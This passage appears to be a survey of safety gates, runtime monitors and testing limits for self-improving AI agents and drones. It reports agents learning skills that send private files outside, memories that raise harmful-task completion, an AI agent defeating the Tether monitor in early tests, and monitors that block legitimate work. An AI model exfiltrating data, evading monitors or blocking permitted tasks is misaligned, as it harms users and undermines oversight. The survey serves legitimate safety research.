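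*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) proposes accepting any change to a neural network that keeps it close enough to a version known to be safe. For example, suppose a robot's controller keeps it at least a distance m from every obstacle on a fixed set of trips. If the controller's weights change by a distance r, the robot's path moves by at most L·r, where L is a Lipschitz constant. Any version whose weights lie within m/L of the original therefore moves the path by less than m, and the robot still misses every obstacle. These versions form a ball around the original, so the update gate only has to measure how far the new weights are from the original ones. The gate is sound for those trips if m and L are correct.

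### A ceiling for gates that classify

Many update gates accept a change without proving anything about it, if some of its features, such as a test score or a pattern in the weights, resemble those of earlier safe changes. Scrivens calls such a gate a classifier and proves a limit on how useful it can be.

The limit involves two rates for each update n. The false acceptance rate δₙ is the probability that the gate accepts the change if it is unsafe. The true acceptance rate TPRₙ is the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens wants the false acceptance rates to add up to a finite number over an endless series of updates, which leaves a chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. The true acceptance rates should add up to infinity, because otherwise the agent eventually stops improving.

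The argument assumes that the features of safe and unsafe changes overlap, so no feature value guarantees safety. Let r(x) be how many times more common the feature value x is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. The true acceptance rate is then the integral of r(x) over all accepted values, weighted by how common each value is among unsafe changes. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on integrals, gives:

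TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

Here β lies between 0 and 1, and C depends on β and on how much the two groups differ. As the false acceptance rate approaches zero, so does the true acceptance rate. If δₙ shrinks like 1/n^p, with p greater than 1, its sum is finite, and the bound on TPRₙ shrinks like 1/n^(pβ). If the groups overlap enough, β can be large enough for pβ to exceed 1, in which case the true acceptance rates also have a finite sum.

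For example, if the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow normal distributions with means one standard deviation apart, the inequality holds with β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.72. If δₙ = 1/n², the true acceptance rates add up to less than 9.8. On average, the gate would accept fewer than ten improvements in an endless series, even if every proposed change were safe.

The theorem has an exception when the false acceptance rate shrinks more slowly, for example like 1/(n ln² n), because a classifier can then in principle meet both conditions. Scrivens therefore also calculates a ceiling for a finite number of updates, which applies to any schedule.

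The best-known figure from this calculation is for a million updates and a total risk budget of 1, again with averages one standard deviation apart. The best strategy spreads the budget evenly, so the false acceptance rate at each update is one in a million. This requires a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average score of unsafe changes, which is 3.75 standard deviations above the average for safe changes. Only about 87 in a million safe changes score that high, so the classifier accepts about 87 improvements.

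Scrivens contrasts this with about 500,000 for a sound verifier, assuming it accepts half of all safe changes. The theorem establishes only that a sound verifier can accept some safe changes, so 500,000 is an illustration, not a finding about any existing verifier.

Both totals also assume that all million proposals are safe, but a risk budget of 1 means one expected mistake only if all of them are unsafe. If half are safe, the classifier accepts about 44 improvements and, on average, 0.5 unsafe changes. A budget of 1 is also high for safety-critical use. With a budget of 0.01, the classifier would accept only about two improvements, even if every proposal were safe.

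A developer can raise the ceiling a great deal by finding features that better separate safe changes from unsafe ones. When the averages for the two groups are three standard deviations apart, the same calculation gives about 40,000 accepted improvements. When they are five apart, it gives about 597,000, which is more than with the assumed verifier.

The contrast between classifiers and verifiers is also less fundamental than it looks. The ball around a safe version contains only safe changes, so a classifier could apply the verifier's rule if its features included the distance from that version. It is limited because they don't. Scrivens accepts that a classifier may succeed if developers restrict updates to a region they have verified in advance, and that the result may not apply to changes from a discrete set. Many updates to language-model agents, such as a new instruction, memory or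 tool, are discrete.

### What "safe" meant in the experiments

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested both kinds of gate on a simulated robot that moves among three circular obstacles. Its controller has 240 weights, and each proposed update changes them at random. All 18 classifiers failed the two conditions. One fixed classifier accepted 37% of unsafe changes and only 42% of safe ones. Another, which Scrivens retrained every 50 updates, had a false acceptance rate of 2% but rejected everything after update 42. The features carried little information, and in three other simulated robots their averages for safe and unsafe changes were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart. These results illustrate the theorem more than they test it, because any gate with a constant positive false acceptance rate must fail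 when that rate is summed over endless updates.

The ball verifier accepted 500 out of 500 changes without an error, but those changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones given to the classifiers. The classifiers' changes had a typical length of about 0.155, while the ball had a radius of 0.0073, so the verifier would have accepted almost none of them. When Scrivens used a proven value of L instead of an estimate, the ball was even smaller, with a radius of 0.00003 for a controller with 17,408 weights.

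Staying inside a ball also limits how much an agent can improve. Deliberate optimisation within one raised the robot's performance by about 3%. To improve it further, Scrivens moves to the best version found so far, measures its safety margin again and draws a new ball around it. Each move requires verifying the agent again, so the method reduces the number of proofs needed but does not eliminate them.

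The GPT-2 experiment used a much weaker definition of safety. Scrivens varied 147,456 weights added to the model and counted a version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. A model that fluently explained how to build a weapon could pass this test. All 50 random changes inside the ball passed, but so did 92 of the 100 outside it. The reported true acceptance rate of 0.352 is the 50 safe changes inside the ball divided by all 142 safe changes in the sample, so it depends on how many changes Scrivens drew inside and outside the ball. It does not predict how many useful updates the gate would accept. L was also estimated from random trials, then multiplied by five as a precaution, so the false acceptance rate of zero is not proven.

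A later test used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The gate moved to a new ball 42 times during 200 training steps, and Scrivens found no safety violations. A stricter check, with 50 prompts covering five types of attack, found 20 violations that the simpler check could not detect. Scrivens states that the experiment validates the mechanism, not the adequacy of the safety check.

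The small robot is "safe" in the narrow but real sense that it hits no obstacle on 100 fixed trips. For the language models, "safe" means little more than staying close to a version that passed a particular check.

### Programs that depend on the gate's decision

Moser and colleagues prove a separate limit that does not depend on overlapping statistics. An automatic gate that reaches a decision on every program it receives cannot be both sound (accepting only real improvements) and complete (accepting all of them).

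The proof constructs a program that defeats the gate. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and any program that outputs 1 counts as better. The new program runs the gate on its own code. If the gate accepts the new program, it outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better. If the gate rejects the new program, it outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

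Randomizing the gate or hiding its code does not remove the problem, although hiding the code may prevent an attacker from finding the program that defeats the gate. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person.

This result does not rule out a safe update gate. The drone company could still accept only planners that come with a valid proof of the clearance rule, as long as it was willing to reject some good ones.

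The impossibility also disappears if the developers fix in advance how many steps the gate runs each program for, how many proposals it considers and how long each proposal can take to generate. The gate can then try every proposal and choose one that scores higher. The self-referring program no longer works, because it would have to run the gate, which takes longer than the time limit, and a program that exceeds the limit scores zero.

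The guarantee then applies only to the score within the time limit, and that score can rise while the agent gets worse. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this happens. In a version with ten tasks, the program at first solves all ten, but too slowly to count, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, all correctly accepted under the gate's rule, the measured score is 5, but the program can solve only five of the tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

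### Tests that stay valid at every look

A gate that relies on tests has some chance of error at each update. Developers like to watch the results arrive and stop once a new version looks good enough. Ordinary tests assume a sample size chosen in advance, so this practice raises the error rate. An anytime-valid test keeps its error bound however often the developers look and whenever they stop.

A betting game shows how this is possible. The company wants to reject any planner that breaches the clearance rule in 1% or more of randomly chosen simulated flights. A gambler starts with £1 and, before each flight, bets everything that the planner won't breach the rule. A flight without a breach multiplies the money by 1/0.99, and a breach loses it all. If the planner breaches the rule in exactly 1% of flights, expected wealth stays at £1, and if it does so more often, expected wealth falls.

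Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the gambler's chance of ever reaching £100 in such a game to at most 1%. A gambler who stops on reaching £100 still has an expected wealth of at most £1, and a chance above 1% of holding £100 would push that expectation above £1. The gate can therefore accept the planner once the gambler has £100, which takes 459 clean flights. If the true breach rate is 1% or more, the chance of a wrong acceptance is at most 1%, even if the developers check after every flight.

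Even a good planner can fail under this all-or-nothing bet. One that breaches the rule in 0.1% of flights has only a 63% chance of completing 459 clean flights in a row. If the gambler stakes only part of the money each time, a single breach doesn't lose all of it, but a clean run takes longer to reach £100.

The 1% limit applies to one update. If the company tested 100 unsafe planners independently at this level, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 63%. To keep the total chance below 1% over any number of updates, the gate can give update k an error budget of 0.01/(k(k+1)). Because 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first K budgets add up to 0.01 × (1 − 1/(K+1)), which is always below 0.01. The total limit holds even if the tests are not independent.

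| Update | Error budget | Clean flights needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 528 |
| 10 | 0.00009 | 926 |
| 100 | 0.00000099, about one in a million | 1,376 |
| 10,000 | about one in 10 billion | 2,292 |

The gate can remain useful for a long time because the number of flights rises slowly even though the error budget falls quickly. This does not contradict Scrivens's ceiling, which applies when the gate has the same amount of information about every update, because here the gate collects more evidence for later updates.

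The drone's guarantee allows only about one breach per million flights, but a planner could pass this test with a breach rate thousands of times higher. The gate would need about 5.3 million flights without a breach to establish a rate of one in a million at the first update.

In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use Ville's inequality in an update gate called BranchCert. In each round, a program proposes several edited copies of itself, and the gate compares them with the current version on a fixed set of tasks. It reads the scores in random order and stops when it can accept a copy or reject them all. If it runs out of budget first, it keeps the current version. Wang and colleagues tested it on six recorded runs in which the language model Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own instructions. BranchCert decided every round correctly after reading an average of 19.4% of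 the scores. Developers can divide a total error limit among the rounds, as in the drone example.

### Errors outside the error budget

BranchCert's guarantee concerns the table of scores that a full evaluation would have produced. The error limit covers the risk that the scores read so far are unrepresentative of that table, but not the risk that the scores themselves are wrong.

For the drone, the evaluator is a flight simulator. If the simulator assumes that the drone always brakes at 4 m/s², but a strong tailwind reduces this to 3 m/s², a planner that brakes too late in that wind can still complete every simulated flight without a breach. More simulated flights would only add to the evidence for accepting it. The gate would almost certainly accept this unsafe planner, even though the calculated risk of ever accepting one would still be below 1%.

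Chen and colleagues point to the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a design in which the agent and the evaluator evolve together. A record of every accepted update may then fail to show a decline in safety, because the standard for accepting updates has changed too.

Even an accurate evaluation goes out of date if the environment changes, for example when the new cycle path opens under the power line. The company then has to retest the current planner, even if it has not changed since its last certificate.

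Small permitted losses can add up too. BranchCert lets developers require a gain on some tasks while allowing a limited loss on others, and it always compares a new version with the current one. If the limit is one percentage point per update, twenty correctly approved updates can lower a score by twenty points. The company could prevent this by also comparing each new planner with the original.

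### Drift in agents that learn from experience

Experiments with language-model agents show that updates can make an agent both more useful and less safe. Chen and colleagues describe how this can happen when the update gate leaves out a relevant safety condition. The gate can then keep accepting updates that succeed because they ignore that condition.

One of the strongest experiments in their survey, *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), studies agents that save successful procedures as "skills" for later use. In one scenario, a user asks a programming agent to add a script that sends local configuration files to a team address, and to save this as the standard method. Later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent sets up one that sends private files to an outside address.

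The study tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all with the same language model. Each agent worked through nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, in alternating blocks. It then received three harmless tasks in a new session, with only its saved skills carried over. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in the new session. Learning also improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, so a gate that judged updates only by usefulness could have favoured the dangerous ones.

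Drift can also occur without malicious tasks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* reports that memories of harmless work alone led all seven language models tested to carry out more harmful instructions in all three sets of tests. On BrowserART, a set of harmful web tasks, the share of tasks carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

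A control experiment ruled out longer prompts as the cause. GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51% with a growing memory, but was only 38% when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The memories mostly described how to complete tasks, which seems to have made the agents more likely to act when they should have refused. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but also made the agents refuse harmless requests more often.

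An update gate can reduce drift without eliminating it. Mao and colleagues built one called SafeEvolve and tested it on one of the agents. When the agent writes a skill, a critic rates its risk, and another component can delete or narrow the unsafe parts but cannot add anything. The gate also ranks riskier skills lower when the agent looks for one to use. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The gate is not sound, because if it cannot produce a safer version of a skill, it adds the original to the library with a record of the risk.

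Language models also judged whether the agents had caused harm. In a sample that people checked, an independent judge model disagreed with the human majority in 6.4% of cases, about as often as two people disagreed with each other. If an update gate relied on such a judge, the gate's real false acceptance rate could be far above the one in a million allowed at update 100, no matter how many tests it ran.

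Removing a harmful update can be difficult because later updates may have copied it. Chen and colleagues cite the SkillJack experiment, in which 80% of attacks that worked through a learned skill survived after the researchers deleted the records behind it. In another experiment, EVOMAL, agents used malicious skills as models for new ones. The researchers removed the eight original skills, but by the fifth round an agent based on Qwen3 was writing skills with the same harmful pattern in 68% of tasks. Agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned to normal immediately. Chen and colleagues found little research on whether repairs last once an agent starts learning again. If the power company discovers that some of its flight records are wrong, it therefore has to delete them and also find and re-test every later planner that learned from them.

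## Safety enforced by a separate monitor

The power company could also leave the planner unproved and install a runtime monitor between the planner and the motors, together with a simple braking program. Whenever a command would bring the drone too close to a person, the monitor blocks it and the braking program takes over. The developers prove only that the monitor and the braking program work. The proof covers version 50 of the planner as well as version 1, because it does not depend on where the commands come from.

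Engineers call this design runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that verifying the safety component gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that developers need not repeat the work when the main controller changes. But a change to the drone itself can invalidate the proof, for example if a heavier camera weakens its braking.

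### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the best-known form of runtime assurance. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a trusted backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software during operation.

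The monitor can't simply check that the drone is at least 10 metres from everyone at the moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but it no longer has room to stop. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore separates admissible states, which break no safety rule, from recoverable states, from which the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Let R be the set of recoverable states, and let F(x, u) be the state that follows state x under command u. The design must satisfy two conditions:

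- No state in R breaks a safety rule, and from every state in R the backup controller's command leads to another state in R.
- The monitor passes on the planner's command u only if F(x, u) is in R. Otherwise it uses the backup controller's command.

A drone that starts in R will therefore stay in R, whatever the planner does. After the update that raised the drone's cruising speed to 9 metres per second, a Simplex monitor would use the current speed to calculate that the drone needs 15.75 metres to stop, and would start braking while the person was still at least 25.75 metres away.

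Developers can calculate R in advance, but this becomes impractical for complicated systems. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends in a state known to be safe, such as hovering well clear of people. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these simulations become more sensitive to errors as the manoeuvre gets longer.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that even the backup controller does not have to be proved safe. The monitor checks each manoeuvre that the backup proposes. If a proposal fails, the system continues with the last one that passed. In the paper's simulations of groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks prevented collisions even though they sometimes produced unsafe commands.

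The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control. If it returns control as soon as the danger passes, the drone may alternate rapidly between flying and braking, which wears out the motors. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the high-performance controller regains control only once the system is safe and stable.

### Shields and barrier functions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Developers can subtract reward for unsafe actions, but this only makes the program less likely to take those actions. A shield is a monitor that removes unsafe actions from the program's choices during training, operation or both.

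A shield must account for more than the next step. It needs a set of safe states, each with at least one action that is certain to lead to another state in the set, and it must allow only such actions. Hobbs and colleagues call this requirement viability. If a shield for the drone only forbade an empty battery, the drone could fly outwards until it had 5% of its charge left, and then no available action would get it home. A viable shield would block any action that left too little charge for the return flight. Unlike Simplex, a shield doesn't need a single backup controller, because the learner can choose among all the actions the shield allows.

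Control barrier functions apply the same idea to continuous movement. They measure how much safety margin is left and limit how fast the system may use it up. For the drone, let s be the distance left before it reaches the 10-metre limit, v its speed towards a person who is standing still, and a its maximum braking rate. Ignoring the reaction delay, the drone can stop in time as long as this quantity is not negative:

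h = 2as − v²

A function h is a control barrier function if, in every state where h ≥ 0, at least one available command satisfies:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant chosen by the developers. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h that are zero at h = 0.) The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all, so h never becomes negative. If the drone brakes at rate u, then dh/dt = 2v(u − a), and the condition becomes:

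u ≥ a − γh/(2v)

With a = 3 m/s², γ = 0.5 per second and a speed of 8 m/s, the drone does not have to brake when it has 30 metres left. At 20 metres it must brake at at least 1.25 m/s², and at 10.7 metres it must brake at the full 3 m/s². Full braking always satisfies the condition, so the drone always has a permitted command.

At each moment, a program finds the permitted command closest to the planner's command. The drone therefore slows gradually, whereas a Simplex monitor does nothing until the last moment and then brakes hard. Finding a suitable h is the difficult part, and it is much harder for systems with many variables. To allow for wind, the developers must also show that a single command satisfies the condition for every gust within a stated limit.

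### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind on F-16 fighters since autumn 2014. In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the human pilot has the role of the unproved controller. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment and compares it with a terrain map. If the path would meet the terrain or a safety buffer above it, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

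In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Auto GCAS then took control and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

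Preventing collisions was the third priority in the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A 1995 study tested how late the system should act by having pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that pilots would not find a recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

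These priorities leave deliberate gaps in the protection. Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can also turn it off or choose a mode with smaller safety buffers.

Hobbs and colleagues give the system's reliability as 98%. If this means that it works in 98 out of 100 emergencies, it prevents nearly all the crashes it is meant to, but it is far from a guarantee. For comparison, they cite the commercial aviation standard for the most serious failures, about one in a billion flight hours. Auto GCAS's environment is also unusually easy to model, because the ground does not move and the Air Force has maps of it. The drone's monitor has the harder task of locating people, who move and are not mapped.

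### The aviation standard ASTM F3269

ASTM International's standard F3269 adapts runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft. The first edition followed the Simplex architecture, which concentrates verification on the monitor, the backup controller and the switching logic, so that a manufacturer can use an advanced controller that could not be certified by existing methods. The second edition also allows other kinds of filter, such as those that adjust a command gradually.

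An aircraft built to the standard can have several recovery functions, such as avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Hobbs and colleagues note that these can conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary, one design avoids the ground first, and the aircraft may then cross the boundary. A single program that considers all the dangers together can find a better manoeuvre, but it takes more time and money to develop.

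F3269 gives developers a recognised structure for their evidence, but they still have to provide the evidence itself, such as measurements of how hard the drone brakes in a tailwind.

### Three proved guardrails for software agents

A drone's monitor can use the laws of motion to predict what a command will do. The effects of a software agent's command are often harder to predict, since a single line can start a program that reads hundreds of files. Three systems published in 2026 deal with this differently.

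*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to describe each action in a fixed format. A program translates the description into logic, and an automatic solver checks whether the action is consistent with the current state and a list of written rules. In one example, an agent may transfer at most 500 per day, and only a user with high privileges may change the limit. The solver blocks any transfer that would take the day's total above 500.

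*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei system of the same name that supervises agents operating physical devices. Each device function has a "contract" that states when the agent may use it, what effect it should have, what evidence would confirm the effect, and what the agent may do if something goes wrong.

Google DeepMind's Tether supervises agents that type commands into a computer. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds back network requests, and records what the command does (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, *Tether*, 2026). It makes the changes permanent only if a policy allows them. Tether also attaches labels such as "public" or "secret" to files, and the labels follow the data when the agent copies it. Tether can therefore let an agent upload a harmless report but block the same command once the agent has copied sensitive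 data into it.

| System | What the researchers proved | What users must trust without proof |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' guardrail | If the starting state obeys the written rules, so does every state the agent can reach | Every action passes through the checker and does only what its description states; the agent cannot alter the rules; the solver works correctly |
| ADF-EA | The system accepts a task as complete only if its stated requirements are met; it repeats a physical action only as a permitted retry or to restore a condition that the next step needs | The contracts are correct; accepted sensor evidence is true and still current; every action passes through the system; the program follows the proved rules |
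| Tether | Seven properties hold for every sequence of modelled actions that a particular 24-rule policy allows | The operating system, the recording of commands, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, the translation of recorded events into modelled actions, and the proof software |

One of Tether's seven properties is that secret data never reaches an outside computer. Another is that an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data cannot gain administrator rights. A language model drafted the proofs, and the theorem prover Lean checked them. The proofs hold for action sequences of any length, but only if Tether translates the recorded events correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested this translation with randomly generated tasks and with an AI agent that was told to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after the researchers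 fixed the faults they found.

Wu and colleagues' guardrail also relies on each action having only one possible outcome, as is the case in their model. The solver allows an action if at least one outcome is consistent with the rules. If a real transfer could have two outcomes, one of them forbidden, the check as described could still allow it.

Li and colleagues also prove that no controller can always resolve a lost confirmation. Suppose a laboratory robot receives a command to add one dose of a chemical, and the confirmation never arrives. If no available observation can show whether the robot added the dose, repeating the command risks a double dose, and not repeating it risks leaving the dose out. No controller can guarantee all three of finishing the task, avoiding a double dose and never falsely reporting success, so ADF-EA drops the guarantee of finishing.

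### What the tests measured, and the work they lost

Wu and colleagues report no successful attacks and no false alarms in simulated money transfers with five language models. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision on average, compared with about 15 seconds for a language model acting as judge. They also report that the guardrail stopped one 12-round attempt to take data out of a simulated company network. They present the experiments as illustrations, not as a statistical test. The absence of false alarms is weak evidence because the harmless transfers were chosen to satisfy all the rules, so the experiments could not show whether the guardrail would block legitimate payments that the rules had failed to anticipate.

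The main test of ADF-EA used 17 simulated situations, and the task could properly be completed in 14 of them. ADF-EA completed all 14 with adequate evidence, sent no forbidden commands and blocked none of the 53 legitimate requests. The three comparison methods each sent between 10 and 14 forbidden commands.

Other tests of ADF-EA show that its caution can prevent an agent from finishing a task. In three household simulations, the agent put an object into a container, but evidence that it had done so was withheld. ADF-EA blocked the agent from repeating the action or closing the container, so all three tasks went unfinished. In a separate test of six new combinations of known actions, ADF-EA failed to start one because it represented the goal incorrectly. All three comparison methods completed that task.

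Tether has the largest test of the three. Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of programming agents and compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor based on a language model in the programming tool Claude Code:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, out of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, out of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode with its standard rules | 315 | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 | 55 (3.5%) |

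In 50 of the 74 harmless runs that Tether interrupted, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and in 7 it had contacted an undeclared outside computer. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 blocks correct. Most of the other 17 came from broad searches that opened secret files, whether or not the agent used their contents. An agent in a recorded run cannot respond to a block by trying another command, so the 4.7% is the share of runs that Tether interrupted, not the share of tasks that a live agent would have failed to finish.

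The test favours Tether in two ways. The researchers refined its policy by running it on benchmark recordings, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. They also counted only runs in which Tether could model every action. Among the other runs they could replay, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required a judgement about the content of the agent's work, such as whether an edit to a permitted file was malicious. Sistla and colleagues think no formal monitor can make that judgement. Many of the rest involved databases or background programs, which Tether can block or refer to a user but can't yet analyse.

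### Blind spots, missing fallbacks and lost missions

A monitor protects only against dangers that its sensors detect and its rules describe, so the drone's monitor cannot protect the undetected repair worker behind the crossarm. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their system. It proves that an agent breaks none of the written rules, but this does not prove that the agent's behaviour is safe.

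Some systems also have no fallback that is safe in all conditions. A drone can hover, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can wait in a safe orbit, but only in some situations are these safe. Hovering keeps a drone 10 metres from a person only if that person stands still. If the person keeps approaching, the drone has to climb or retreat, and it may be unable to do either if there is a power line above it and a second person behind it. The set of recoverable states is then much smaller than it would appear from the stopping distance. In a real case, Waymo's taxis stalled during the San Francisco blackout, and stopping was itself a hazard.

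Actions that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. A home-control agent might have permission to close all the windows and to light a gas heater. Unless a rule connects the two actions, the monitor allows both. Keeping a record of earlier actions helps, as with the running total of transfers and Tether's labels, but only for combinations that someone has thought of. Safeguards can also interfere with each other, as with the driverless car's steering limit and automatic braking.

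Finally, a monitor can block so often that the mission fails. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study of recorded agent runs in which general-purpose formal rules raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms are false when real attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, a monitor with Tether's results would block about 47 harmless runs for every attack. People who get this many false alarms may start approving everything, or switch the monitor off, as the F-16 pilot predicted.

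An adaptive agent can make this problem worse. If the drone's planner learns only from the number of pylons it photographs, it may learn to fly as fast as the monitor permits. It would then trigger the braking program more often, and a later version might photograph fewer pylons than the original, even though the monitor's proof would still hold. Sistla and colleagues note that Tether, as a runtime monitor, cannot enforce liveness, so it can prevent forbidden actions but can't ensure that the agent ever finishes its work. The company needs separate evidence that each new planner still does its job.

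### The case for a small proved component

Defenders of runtime assurance reply that a monitor can be worth having even if it doesn't make the whole agent safe. Auto GCAS can save a pilot who has passed out in a dive, though it does nothing about engine failure or enemy missiles. The backup can also be much simpler than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that a Simplex backup doesn't need all the learning controller's abilities. A program that only brakes and hovers is far easier to prove correct than one that plans an inspection.

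A monitor with exact rules is also easier to repair than one based on a language model. When testers got past Tether, the researchers could trace each failure to a specific fault and correct it. Changing a language model's instructions may fix one mistake but leave similar ones uncorrected.

This reply is convincing for hazards that developers can define exactly, sensors can measure and a fallback can avoid. Wu and colleagues recommend their method for a short list of absolute limits, not for broad business rules. A ban on sending secret files to outside computers fits that description, but a requirement that the agent's code contain nothing malicious does not.

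A separate monitor can enforce part of the drone's clearance rule. With a proved monitor, the company could claim that no update to the planner will make the drone fly within 10 metres of a stationary person whom the detector has located, provided that the drone brakes at 3 m/s² or more. To extend the claim to everyone, the company would need a fallback for people who move towards the drone and evidence of how often the detector misses someone.

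## What test results can establish

The power company cannot use a theorem to work out how often the drone's detector misses someone. It has to test the detector on people in the fields and on the pylons where the drone will encounter them, and count the misses. When failures have to be very rare, even a long test without a single miss is only weak evidence that they are rare enough.

### Three divided by the number of trials

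Suppose the detector misses a person with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it finds the person in all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record, the testers can rule out every value of p that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

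p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a miss, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of people. The 95% means that a detector with a miss rate of 1% or more would have passed the test at most 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would then need about 470 trials to make the same claim. The formula assumes that the company fixed n in advance. If it checks the results as they arrive, it needs the anytime-valid tests described earlier.

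Conversely, the amount of failure-free testing needed to support a target is about 3 divided by the permitted failure rate. IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, each level limits the probability of a dangerous failure when the system has to act. For a system in frequent or continuous use, each level limits dangerous failures per hour. The table uses the highest failure rate each level permits.

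| Target | Highest permitted failure rate | Clean testing for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score of 90% | 1 in 10 tasks | 30 tasks |
| Benchmark score of 99% | 1 in 100 tasks | 300 tasks |
| SIL 1, occasional use | 1 in 10 demands | 30 demands |
| SIL 2, occasional use | 1 in 100 demands | 300 demands |
| SIL 3, occasional use | 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
| SIL 4, occasional use | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
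| SIL 1, continuous use | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| SIL 2, continuous use | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million hours (340 years) |
| SIL 3, continuous use | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4, continuous use | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |
| Catastrophic failure in civil aviation | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

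SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for programming agents, has 500 tasks. Solving all of them would support a claim that an agent's failure rate is below 0.6%, provided that the tasks were a fair sample of its real work. That rate is within the SIL 2 limit for occasional use, but the standard also prescribes how developers must work, so a test result alone isn't enough to earn a level. The drone's guarantee allows about one breach per million flights. To support it by testing alone, the company would need 3 million flights without a breach. At half an hour per flight, that would take one drone about 170 years of continuous flying.

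### Targets that testing alone cannot reach

Aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours for a critical system is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official requirement left out software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini consider unreasonable when every other risk has to meet a numerical target.

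Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such a test would take. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

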